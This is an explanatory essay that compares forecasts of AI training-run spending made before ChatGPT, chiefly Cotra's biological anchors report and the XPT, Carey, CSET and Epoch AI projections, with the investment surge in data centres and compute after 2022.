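# The AI investment surge after ChatGPT and the forecasts of training spending made before it

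## Why AI forecasts need a spending assumption, and what changed after ChatGPT

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start by estimating how much computing power developers will be able to use in a given year and what a system that used that much could do. Computing power costs money, so every such forecast contains an assumption about how much developers will spend. After the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies raised their spending on AI to sums with few precedents in business. Assumptions made before then can now be checked against what companies actually spent.

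Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known of these forecasts in 2020, in what is usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra assumed that by 2025 some developer would spend $1 billion on computing to train a single AI model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) expected the most spent on training one model to be about $35 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar compares the two forecasts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, according to *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* by the research group Epoch AI.

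The last figure is about 500 times the first and 14,000 times the second, but these ratios don't measure the forecasters' error because the figures cover different things. Cotra and the XPT forecasters were estimating the cost of one computation. The five companies were spending the half-trillion on machines for a whole industry, which will run for years.

### From dollars to compute

Developers train modern AI models by trial and error on a huge scale. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a speech-recognition model that guesses what a speaker said, receives the right answer, and repeats this millions of times, improving as it goes. A training run is one continuous computation of this kind that produces a model. Its size is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Bigger models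 and harder tasks need more, and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity.

Cotra's report forecasts when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and how many FLOP a developer could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required amount. In 2021, on Karnofsky's account, it would have cost around a million trillion dollars to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each try takes days, weeks or months of thinking. That is far more than all the wealth in the world, so the forecast depends on how fast the gap closes. It closes as algorithms improve,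 which reduces the FLOP a given result requires, as computing gets cheaper, and as budgets grow. Cotra calls the budget "willingness to spend", meaning the most that any developer would pay for the compute of a single training run in a given year.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes Epoch AI's later Direct Approach model as similar, except that it gets its compute requirement from scaling laws (the measured relation between a model's compute and its performance) instead of from biology.

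Money enters through a simple identity:

> compute of a run (FLOP) = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, a round number close to what forecasters in 2022 expected for the middle of the decade. A $100 million training run would then use 10^26 FLOP, and a $1 billion run would use 10^27. Because compute equals spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, a tenfold error in forecast spending produces a tenfold error in forecast compute.

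The effect of a spending error on a forecast's dates depends on how fast compute is growing. At fourfold a year, which is at the low end of recent estimates for the leading language models, compute takes log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years to grow tenfold. A forecaster who set spending ten times too low, but got everything else right, would therefore predict each compute milestone about 1.7 years too late. That is a small error for a forecast that looks decades ahead, but it is larger if growth is slower. Cotra assumed spending would double every two years after 2025 and the price of compute would halve every two and a half. Under those assumptions, the compute a developer could buy grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year, and the same tenfold error makes the predicted dates 3.7 years too late.

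Errors in the growth rate matter more because they compound. A budget that doubles every two years is 32 times larger after a decade, while one that doubles every four years is just under six times larger. When Hadshar replaced the figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithms in Cotra's model with the XPT superforecasters' medians, the probability that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Of the replaced inputs, the growth rate of spending after 2025 made the most difference.

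The identity also holds for growth rates, so it can be used to estimate how much of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training has risen about 3.5 times a year, and AI chip performance per dollar about 1.49 times a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. The close match is partly luck, since the compute series begins in 2020 and the chip series in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth came from higher spending and a quarter from better chip performance per dollar.

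A forecast can be wrong even with a good spending assumption. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra was fairly close on spending growth but far off on algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate is 200%. By that account, most of the error in Cotra's dates came from something other than the spending assumption.

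### Four kinds of spending

"AI spending" can refer to at least four quantities, which in 2025 and 2026 ranged from perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to trillions.

**The cost of one training run** here means the cost of the compute it uses, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. If the developer rents its chips, this is the rental bill. If it owns them, this is the amortised cost, the share of the purchase price that corresponds to the period of use. For example, a run that occupies a $4 billion cluster for three months of its four-year life costs a sixteenth of the purchase price, or $250 million.

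A developer's yearly compute bill covers its large training runs, the experiments around them, and inference, which is running finished models to answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Neither figure gives the cost of a single training run. Calculating that cost requires knowing how the company divides its computing among research, training and inference. Outsiders have to estimate this split, as Epoch AI began to do for the largest developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

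**Hyperscaler capital expenditure**, or capex, is what the companies with very large cloud data centres spend on long-lived assets. Companies define it differently. Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments for property and equipment, while Microsoft adds finance leases, which are close to buying on credit. Epoch AI therefore used regulatory filings to add up cash payments and new finance leases for all five companies, leaving out operating leases, which are closer to rent. The filings do not show how much of the total is for AI.

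The companies that train the leading models may not get most of the AI hardware, either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Other uses include the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

**Announced projects and commitments** are promises to spend in future years. By late October 2026, five companies had promised more than $3 trillion, made up of about $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). Some of the leases run for up to 30 years, and some of the money has little to do with data centres, such as Google's and Amazon's payments for licensed content. Payment can also come long after the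 promise. Meta has agreed to rent Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana, from 2029, and accounting rules keep the lease off its balance sheet until then, as 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026) explains.

The forecasts from before 2023 concern the first of these quantities. In an interview that Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said the proxy behind the dates was how much computation is needed to train a single model and when that computation becomes affordable. The XPT question was about compute spending in "the largest AI experiment". Capex matters to these forecasts only indirectly, because a huge training run requires a huge stock of chips, but a company that owns the chips can use them for something else.

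Spending on data centres is easy to confuse with spending on training runs. Astral Codex Ten defines willingness to spend as what companies will pay for chips and data centres, and credits Cotra with more or less predicting the data-centre boom. Cotra forecast spending on training runs and made no forecast of data-centre construction. It would be interesting if data-centre spending grew at a similar rate to her forecast, but the forecast still has to be checked against spending on training runs.

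### From ChatGPT to the end of 2026

The boom began in a bad year for technology companies. In August 2022, Cotra had judged a billion-dollar training run by 2025 slightly less likely than before because the market had fallen.

- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, whom CIO Dive quotes, dates the especially strong growth in hyperscalers' capex and capacity from this point.
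- **2023.** OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Sales of AI chips by Nvidia, the dominant supplier, more than quadrupled over the year, and hyperscaler capex began a climb that was still going on at the end of 2025.
- **August 2024.** Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.
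- **2025.** OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres for the second year in a row. Late in the year Meta, which already owned more AI chips than OpenAI rented, signed large contracts to rent computing from other companies as well.
- **First half of 2026.** Revenue at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, more than tripled in a single quarter on an annualised basis. Both companies signed further contracts for computing, and Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1.
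- **October 2026.** Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) reported that in the third quarter they had spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributes the fall partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor outlook from the chipmaker Intel.

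Quiroz-Gutierrez also puts total planned capex for 2026 at up to $828 billion. This figure includes SpaceX but not Oracle, so it does not continue Epoch AI's series for the earlier years.

### What would count as a regime change

One explanation for the boom is that AI spending began to follow a different growth path after ChatGPT and stayed on it. Statisticians call a lasting change in the process that produces a series a regime change, or structural break. After such a change, a model that fitted the earlier data no longer describes the later data.

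Very large totals do not show that a growth trend changed, because a cost that steadily grows 3.5 times a year goes from $10 million to $1.5 billion in four years. A sudden jump does not show it either if the old growth rate returns afterwards. Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, and whether that was a new trend or a single step upwards depends on how fast they had grown before. The answer may also depend on which quantity is measured. Epoch AI describes the compute of the largest language-model runs with one growth rate from 2020 onwards, including the period after ChatGPT's release, whereas the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year after that. A forecast can also be badly wrong about a trend that never changed, so a missed forecast is weak evidence of a change.

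The first question is what Cotra and the other forecasters assumed before 2023, and why. The next are how much of the later construction went into any single training run, and how much the most expensive run cost. It also matters whether spending grew faster after ChatGPT or an existing trend reached sums large enough for people to notice. Some forecasters gave a 90% range, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten, so their ranges need to be compared with what happened. A further difficulty is that many of the models treat budgets and chip prices as separate inputs, although a surge in demand can change spending, chip supply and the amount of compute all at once. The last question is what a careful observer could have foreseen in 2022, with share prices falling and ChatGPT not yet public.

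## The spending curve in the biological anchors report

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) (TAI is transformative AI) is a draft in four documents, with spreadsheets for the calculations. The fourth document contains the forecast of willingness to spend, in which spending on the largest training run climbs quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then more slowly to about $100 billion in 2040, and levels off near 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra argued for each of these stages separately, and the arguments aren't equally strong.

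### The climb to $1 billion in 2025

In 2020 the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II. It cost roughly $1 million, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, which analyzes Cotra's model in detail. Cotra thought that companies had already completed larger runs without publishing them, perhaps for the language models behind Google Assistant or Google Translate. She guessed that these runs were two to eight times larger than AlphaStar's and cost $2 million to $8 million, according to passages from her report that Hadshar reproduces.

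She then expected fast growth. She thought it "quite likely" that some developer would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Her best guess for 2025 was $1 billion.

To get there, spending on the largest run would have to double about every six months. Cotra considered this consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. Google's parent Alphabet had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, so a $1 billion run would have used less than 1% of it. It was less clear whether a company would want to spend that much. Cotra thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars, about a third of that amount, for a run in return for "promising research results and/or very modest value-added for now".

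The evidence on the recent pace was also weaker than it looked. The best-known source, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, according to Hadshar. Later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months. Epoch AI adds that the faster trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published it.

These growth rates are for compute, and some of the growth came from cheaper computing. If compute doubles every six months while its price halves every two and a half years, spending doubles only about every seven and a half months. Over five years, that multiplies spending by about 250. Starting from AlphaStar's $1 million in 2020, spending would reach $250 million in 2025. Starting from the $2 million to $8 million that Cotra guessed for unreleased runs, it would reach $500 million to $2 billion. On the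 slower trend, the $1 billion figure depends heavily on a guess about runs that nobody outside the companies had seen.

Cotra's early figures don't fit a single growth rate either. Going from $20 million to $80 million in a year is a doubling every six months, and at that pace spending would pass $1 billion in late 2023. For spending to reach $1 billion only at the end of 2025, growth would have to slow to a doubling every thirteen months after 2021. The six-month figure does fit a rise from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, which is ten doublings in five years, and she may have had that calculation in mind. The inconsistency doesn't affect her dates for transformative AI, because the spreadsheet starts in 2025 and the 2020 and 2021 figures only help make its starting value plausible.

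Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 could refer to the beginning or the end of that year, which makes a fourfold difference when spending doubles every six months. She was also forecasting when a developer would complete a run, and she expected a delay before anyone published it. It is therefore hard to establish from published runs that her figure was too high, although they could be enough to establish that it was too low.

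### From $1 billion to $100 billion

For the years after 2025, Cotra asked a different question. She supposed that a company had already worked its way up to $1 billion runs and now had a chance of training a transformative model. How much more would it be willing and able to pay over the next couple of decades? Hadshar quotes the steps of the answer:

1. **Cash.** At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Cotra thought such a company could put tens of billions into a sufficiently lucrative project fairly quickly, with the agreement of only a few people at the top. Apple also had over $100 billion and could move into AI over five to ten years.
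2. **Borrowing.** The market value of large technology companies tended to be about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project like this, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.
3. **Growth.** If AI kept progressing, these companies would become a larger share of the economy over the following twenty years, and would find it easier to borrow and to attract investors. Cotra concluded that by about 2040 one company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.
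4. **From the project to the run.** The project would also have to pay for salaries, data, training environments and experiments at smaller scales. Cotra guessed that the whole would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final training run. That left about $100 billion for the run itself.

The last two steps allow a wide range of results. If "hundreds of billions" means anything from $200 billion to $900 billion, dividing by 2 to 10 gives a final training run of $20 billion to $450 billion. The $100 billion figure is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so it is a fair summary of the guesses. But spending would double every 3.5 years from 2025 to 2040 at the low end, and every 1.7 years at the high end.

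The curve is also an argument about what a company could afford to spend on training if it saw the prospect of an enormous payoff from a transformative model. Cotra based the amount on cash and borrowing power, not on an estimate of yearly AI product revenue and the share of it that would go into training. If a company spent less than the curve in some year because it saw no such prospect, that wouldn't show that Cotra had misjudged how much companies could afford.

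Cotra derived the $100 billion estimate for 2040 separately, from balance sheets, so a different starting value for 2025 would change the growth rate between the two but not the estimate. If she had started from $300 million in 2025 and kept $100 billion for 2040, spending would have had to double about every 1.8 years.

### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

No company or country can indefinitely increase its spending on one computation faster than the economy grows. Cotra assumed that growth in spending would eventually fall to the growth rate of the largest national economy. She put that rate at 3% a year, similar to the United States average over the previous few decades.

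Cotra looked at two US government projects to decide how high to set the ceiling. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, an average of about 0.3% a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years, an average of about 0.9% a year. She set the maximum for a single training run at 1% of GDP.

Other estimates of the two projects are similar. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that annual spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project (about $122 billion in today's economy) and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo (about $244 billion). So 1% is a bit higher than either.

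Cotra applied the 1% only to the compute for the final run, which complicates the comparison. If a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, a project at the ceiling would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The Manhattan Project's total cost was near the bottom of that range, and Apollo's 3.6% also falls within it. At the top, the project would cost nearly three times as much as Apollo relative to the economy. The precedents therefore support the ceiling reasonably well if the final run makes up a large part of the project's cost, and much less well if it makes up a tenth.

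One could also question the choice of a national economy, since the companies in Cotra's argument sell worldwide. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so a ceiling of 1% of world GDP would be about four times as high, and spending that doubles every two years would take about four more years to reach it.

None of this affects the forecast for the 2020s. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses the same threshold and puts 1% of American GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. With 3% annual growth, that becomes about $260 billion in 2025 and $410 billion in 2040. Cotra's $1 billion training run in 2025 is less than half a percent of that year's threshold, and the $100 billion run in 2040 is about a quarter of the threshold for that year.

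### The curve as a formula

If spending doubles every *d* years from 2025 until it hits the ceiling, then in year *t*:

> spending(t) = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/d) and 1% of GDP(t)
>
> GDP(t) = GDP(2025) × 1.03^(t − 2025)

The table shows the results in billions of dollars for three doubling times. It uses Epoch AI's figure for the ceiling and does not adjust for the small difference between 2020 and 2021 prices.

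| Year | Doubling every 2 years | Every 2.26 years | Every 2.5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2030 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 2040 | 181 | 100 | 64 |
| Meets the ceiling in | 2042, at about 440 | 2045, at about 475 | 2047, at about 510 |

With a two-year doubling time, spending rises from $1 billion in 2025 to $5.7 billion in 2030 and reaches the ceiling in 2042. If GDP grew 2% a year instead of 3%, spending would reach the ceiling less than a year earlier.

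The formula has a sharp corner that Cotra's model doesn't have. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she modelled spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and then gradually level off. A simple way to get the same effect is to add the reciprocals of the two limits:

> 1/spending(t) = 1/(exponential growth) + 1/(1% of GDP)

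The second term has little effect while spending is far below the ceiling. In 2030 the smooth formula gives $5.5 billion and the simple one gives $5.7 billion, but by 2040 they give $125 billion and $181 billion. The simple formula has a corner in 2042, where its two lines cross. The smooth curve has reached only half of the ceiling by then, and it reaches nine tenths around 2050.

### Why the doubling time is sometimes 2 years and sometimes 2.5

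Sources differ on the report's doubling time for spending after 2025. Cotra wrote that $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040 suggest "a doubling time of about two years". Epoch AI's guide and a copy of the template spreadsheet also give two years. But in a comparison with the XPT forecasts, Hadshar lists Cotra's input as 2.5 years, while also reporting the two-year figure for 2025 to 2040. Cotra reviewed that comparison and agreed that it made sense to treat the input as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

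A hundredfold increase takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings, which over 15 years means one doubling every 2.26 years. That rounds to 2 years to the nearest year and 2.5 to the nearest half-year, so the discrepancy between the two figures may be only rounding.

The levelling-off is another possible reason. The spreadsheet's input is the doubling time "at start of period", and the doubling time lengthens as the curve bends towards its ceiling. In the smooth version above, a starting value of two years produces $125 billion in 2040, an average doubling time of about 2.15 years, while a starting value of 2.5 years produces only $55 billion. So if the input describes the beginning of the curve, two years gives a result closer to Cotra's own estimate for 2040. For an average over several decades, 2.5 years would also be reasonable.

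The choice makes little difference in the 2020s. The two versions differ by about 15% in 2027 and about 40% in 2030, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the cost of any given training run. By 2040 the difference is nearly threefold. The 2.5-year doubling time for spending is the same length as Cotra's halving time for the price of compute, but they are separate inputs.

### The bend in 2025

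Spending on Cotra's curve doubles every six months before 2025, or fourfold growth a year, and every two years after that, or growth of about 1.4 times a year. Going from the $20 million she expected for the end of 2020 to $1 billion at the end of 2025 requires a lower rate of about 2.2 times a year, which is still much faster than the growth after 2025.

If the ceiling of 1% of American GDP was right, spending growth had to slow eventually. At fourfold growth a year, spending would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $16 billion in 2027 and reach the ceiling in early 2029. Epoch AI explains that Cotra used 2025 as the starting point of the formal forecast because she expected spending to grow rapidly until then and more slowly afterwards.

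There was less reason to expect the slowdown in 2025 in particular. In Cotra's account, early training runs need only enthusiasm and a modest budget, while runs costing far more than $1 billion need a company to believe in a very large return. Growth could plausibly slow somewhere above $1 billion for that reason, but we can't infer the level or the year from it. The companies she described had enough cash for runs costing tens of billions of dollars.

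The forecast depends heavily on the date of the bend. If the fast growth lasted two years longer, until 2027, and spending then doubled every two years, the largest run would cost $16 billion instead of $2 billion in 2027, and about $45 billion instead of $5.7 billion in 2030. Spending would stay eight times higher than on Cotra's curve until the ceiling began to matter. Eightfold growth takes six years at the slower rate, so spending after 2027 would reach each level six years earlier. By comparison, lengthening the doubling time from 2 years to 2.5 delays the $5.7 billion run by only a little over a year.

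### Conservative and aggressive settings

Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive forecast alongside the best guess, each with its own spreadsheet. The conservative forecast uses assumptions that imply transformative AI will arrive later, and the aggressive forecast uses assumptions that imply it will arrive sooner. In the conservative forecast, the largest run of 2025 costs $300 million, compared with $1 billion in the best guess.

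If only the 2025 figure changes, to $300 million, and spending still doubles every two years, the whole curve moves about three and a half years later. The largest run then costs $600 million in 2027 and $1.7 billion in 2030, and spending reaches the ceiling around 2046. The $300 million figure matches Cotra's remark that companies would pay "a few hundred million dollars" based on research results alone. It is also close to the $250 million from extending the slower compute trend from AlphaStar. In 2020, someone who put little weight on unreleased runs could reasonably have taken it as the best guess.

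A 2025 starting value above the best guess makes spending reach later levels sooner. If the doubling time stays at two years, each doubling of the starting value brings those levels forward by two years.

Cotra's conservative and aggressive spending figures are scenarios with no probabilities attached, so they should not be read as the ends of a 90% range like those the XPT forecasters gave. An outcome of $250 million in 2025 would be below the conservative figure, but the report does not indicate whether Cotra considered that a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty event.

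The percentages in Cotra's results reflect uncertainty about how much compute a transformative model needs, rather than about spending. Each forecast uses a single spending curve, with one starting value and one doubling time. Cotra was clearly unsure about both, since her reasoning gives ranges such as 2 to 8 times, 10% to 50% and 2 to 10 times, but the spending inputs leave those ranges out.

### The revision of August 2022

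After technology shares fell, Cotra called a billion-dollar training run by 2025 "a little less likely" but gave no new figure. Hadshar kept $1 billion as Cotra's 2025 estimate in the comparison with the XPT.

A fall in share prices should matter more for the later part of the curve than for 2025. The argument for $100 billion in 2040 relies on companies borrowing against their market value, so a lasting fall would directly lower that figure. Companies with $50 billion or $100 billion in cash don't need to borrow for a $1 billion training run. Lower share prices could still make managers cautious and investors less patient with expensive research, which is presumably what worried Cotra. Her judgement was about the mood of companies in a bad year, so it could easily reverse when conditions improved.

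In the same update, Cotra made a much larger change to the estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy. The original report had used an older chip as its reference, although a successor two to three times better per dollar came out at the end of 2020. It had also used public rental prices, while big companies paid a half to a third as much. And it had assumed that training runs achieved about a third of a chip's maximum speed, which developers had since improved to perhaps half. Together these corrections raised the estimate for 2025 nearly tenfold, from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

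A $1 billion run in 2025 would therefore use about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^26. The amount of compute that Cotra had originally expected in 2025 would cost a little over $100 million. The correction for bulk prices also means that the large companies' early runs had cost them less than she had estimated, so their spending would have to grow faster to reach $1 billion than it had seemed in 2020.

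In this update, her overall median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040. The doubt about a billion-dollar run was a reason for a later date, but a small one compared with the reasons for an earlier date.

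## Other forecasts of training cost made before 2023

Cotra cited OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute to support the $1 billion figure. Others calculated from the same analysis that, if the trend continued, training runs would soon cost more than any company could pay, and then more than any country could. In the second half of 2022, two forecasting tournaments asked participants for figures for particular years, and most of the answers amount to tens of millions of dollars for the largest training run of the mid-2020s.

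### A tenfold rise every year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers well-known AI systems from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI's researchers counted a model's operations directly where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough to measure a 300,000-fold rise.

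Doubling every 3.4 months means growing roughly tenfold a year. Chips were not getting cheaper nearly that fast, so most of the growth came from developers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the amortised cost was much lower.

OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" but didn't forecast a future cost. It said companies used most of their neural-network computing for inference, so with enough incentive they could move chips to training or afford many more. It also noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. However, a cost growing tenfold a year would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years.

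### How long the money would last

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, did this calculation more carefully. It needs the cost of the largest run today, the rate at which that cost is growing, and the most that anyone could pay:

> years left = log₁₀(most anyone could pay ÷ cost today) × years per tenfold rise in cost

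For the growth rate, Carey started from a doubling time of 3.5 months in training compute, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records as the figure OpenAI first published. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years. Falling chip prices offset a little of the resulting rise in cost. The price of compute had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but only tenfold every 12 years more recently. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

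(There is a small slip in Carey's footnotes, which treat 0.97 years per tenfold rise as 0.97 tenfold rises per year. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the dates below forward by three to six months.)

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. At public cloud prices the final run would have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, or about $3 million. Starting from $3 million instead of $10 million would add seven to nine months.

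Carey then considered two possible payers:

- **A company** could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, which was about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that sum 3.7 to 4.6 years after July 2018, between spring 2022 and early 2023.
- **The US government** could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share that Cotra later used as a ceiling. The trend would reach it between spring 2023 and summer 2024.

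If specialised chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer, until about 2028 at the latest.

Carey stressed that these are upper bounds. The trend could stop much sooner if AI turned out to be less useful than people hoped, and it could stop suddenly or gradually. After that, compute might keep growing slowly as chips improved. Carey didn't estimate the cost of the largest run in any particular year after the trend ended.

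Carey's calculation was still useful for judging other people's predictions. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing kinds of hardware. On Carey's figures, a training run would have cost between $40 billion and $270 billion by then. Carey called Brockman's prediction bold, since no company could have kept up for that long.

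In fact the trend broke almost immediately, and not for lack of money. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a note from 2021, found that the compute of the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days, and GPT-3 used about 3,640. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.)

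### A training run that costs as much as the American economy

In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a second study of when the trend would have to end. *AI and Compute* estimated the trend's cost using Google's TPU chips, which cost about $450 per petaFLOPS-day at public cloud prices if they ran at full speed without interruption. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the truth, but they deliberately chose low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem.

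Their trendline called for a model of just over one million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. After that it passes several well-known projects in quick succession:

| What the largest run would cost as much as | Cost | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
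| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole American economy | US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would hardly change the last date. The largest run would cost as much as US GDP in November 2026 if the price of compute halved every four years, and in May 2027 if it halved every two years.

Lohn and Musser also asked whether there would be enough chips. They estimated, probably too generously, that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. On that estimate, a single training run on the trendline would need every chip in the world's data centres for three years by December 2025. A tenfold error in their chip estimate would move that date by only a year.

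When something grows about tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the price, the number of chips or the budget moves the projected end of the trend by about a year. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2% of GDP, while Cotra's average for the peak years was 0.9%. Using Cotra's figure would move the date in that row of the table by only four or five months. So the argument that the trend had to end soon was very strong, and it didn't depend on precise estimates.

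But the same argument does little to help forecast the cost of a training run, because it is consistent with growth slowing at $10 million or at $10 billion. A forecast also requires knowing at what cost growth will slow and how fast costs will grow afterwards.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and thought it might already have broken. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as had been spent on the search for the Higgs boson. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 one hundred times larger than GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million, and that a model nearly six times larger again would cost over $2 billion. They described $2 billion as well within the means of a nation-state, whereas Cotra had argued from technology companies' cash reserves that a single company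 could comfortably spend $1 billion by 2025.

They expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop. Besides cost and chip supply, they worried about communication between chips, since the largest models no longer fit on one processor and thousands of processors must constantly exchange results. They thought progress would depend more on efficient algorithms and on adapting existing models to particular uses, as OpenAI had done when it turned GPT-3 into the programming tool Codex. They therefore advised the US government to invest in training and attracting researchers instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on computing.

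Lohn and Musser thought the trend had continued more or less until GPT-3, while the 2021 note dated its end to 2018. They differ because they place the trend line differently. Lohn and Musser's line reaches 20,000 petaFLOPS-days at the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, five or six times what GPT-3 used. The same line gives only about 40 petaFLOPS-days for late 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used 1,860. If the line started at AlphaGo Zero instead, GPT-3 would be nearly 300 times too small. Either way, the largest published training run had barely grown in more than two years, and people making forecasts in 2022 had access to that record.

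### A slower trend and a later limit

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, from 2022, repeated Carey's calculation with a slower trend. Epoch AI had data on more than a hundred important models since 1952, and found that compute had doubled about every six months in the deep learning era and about every 20 months before it. A six-month doubling time means fourfold growth a year, which a budget can sustain for much longer than tenfold growth. Epoch AI considered three scenarios:

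| Scenario | Time for the price of compute to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | The fast trend lasts | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | about 3 | about 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 6 | about 18 years | 5% |

After the fast trend ended, growth would gradually return to roughly the old 20-month doubling. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 possible paths on these assumptions. The median for the largest run in 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. For 2030, the median was 5 × 10^28 FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29.

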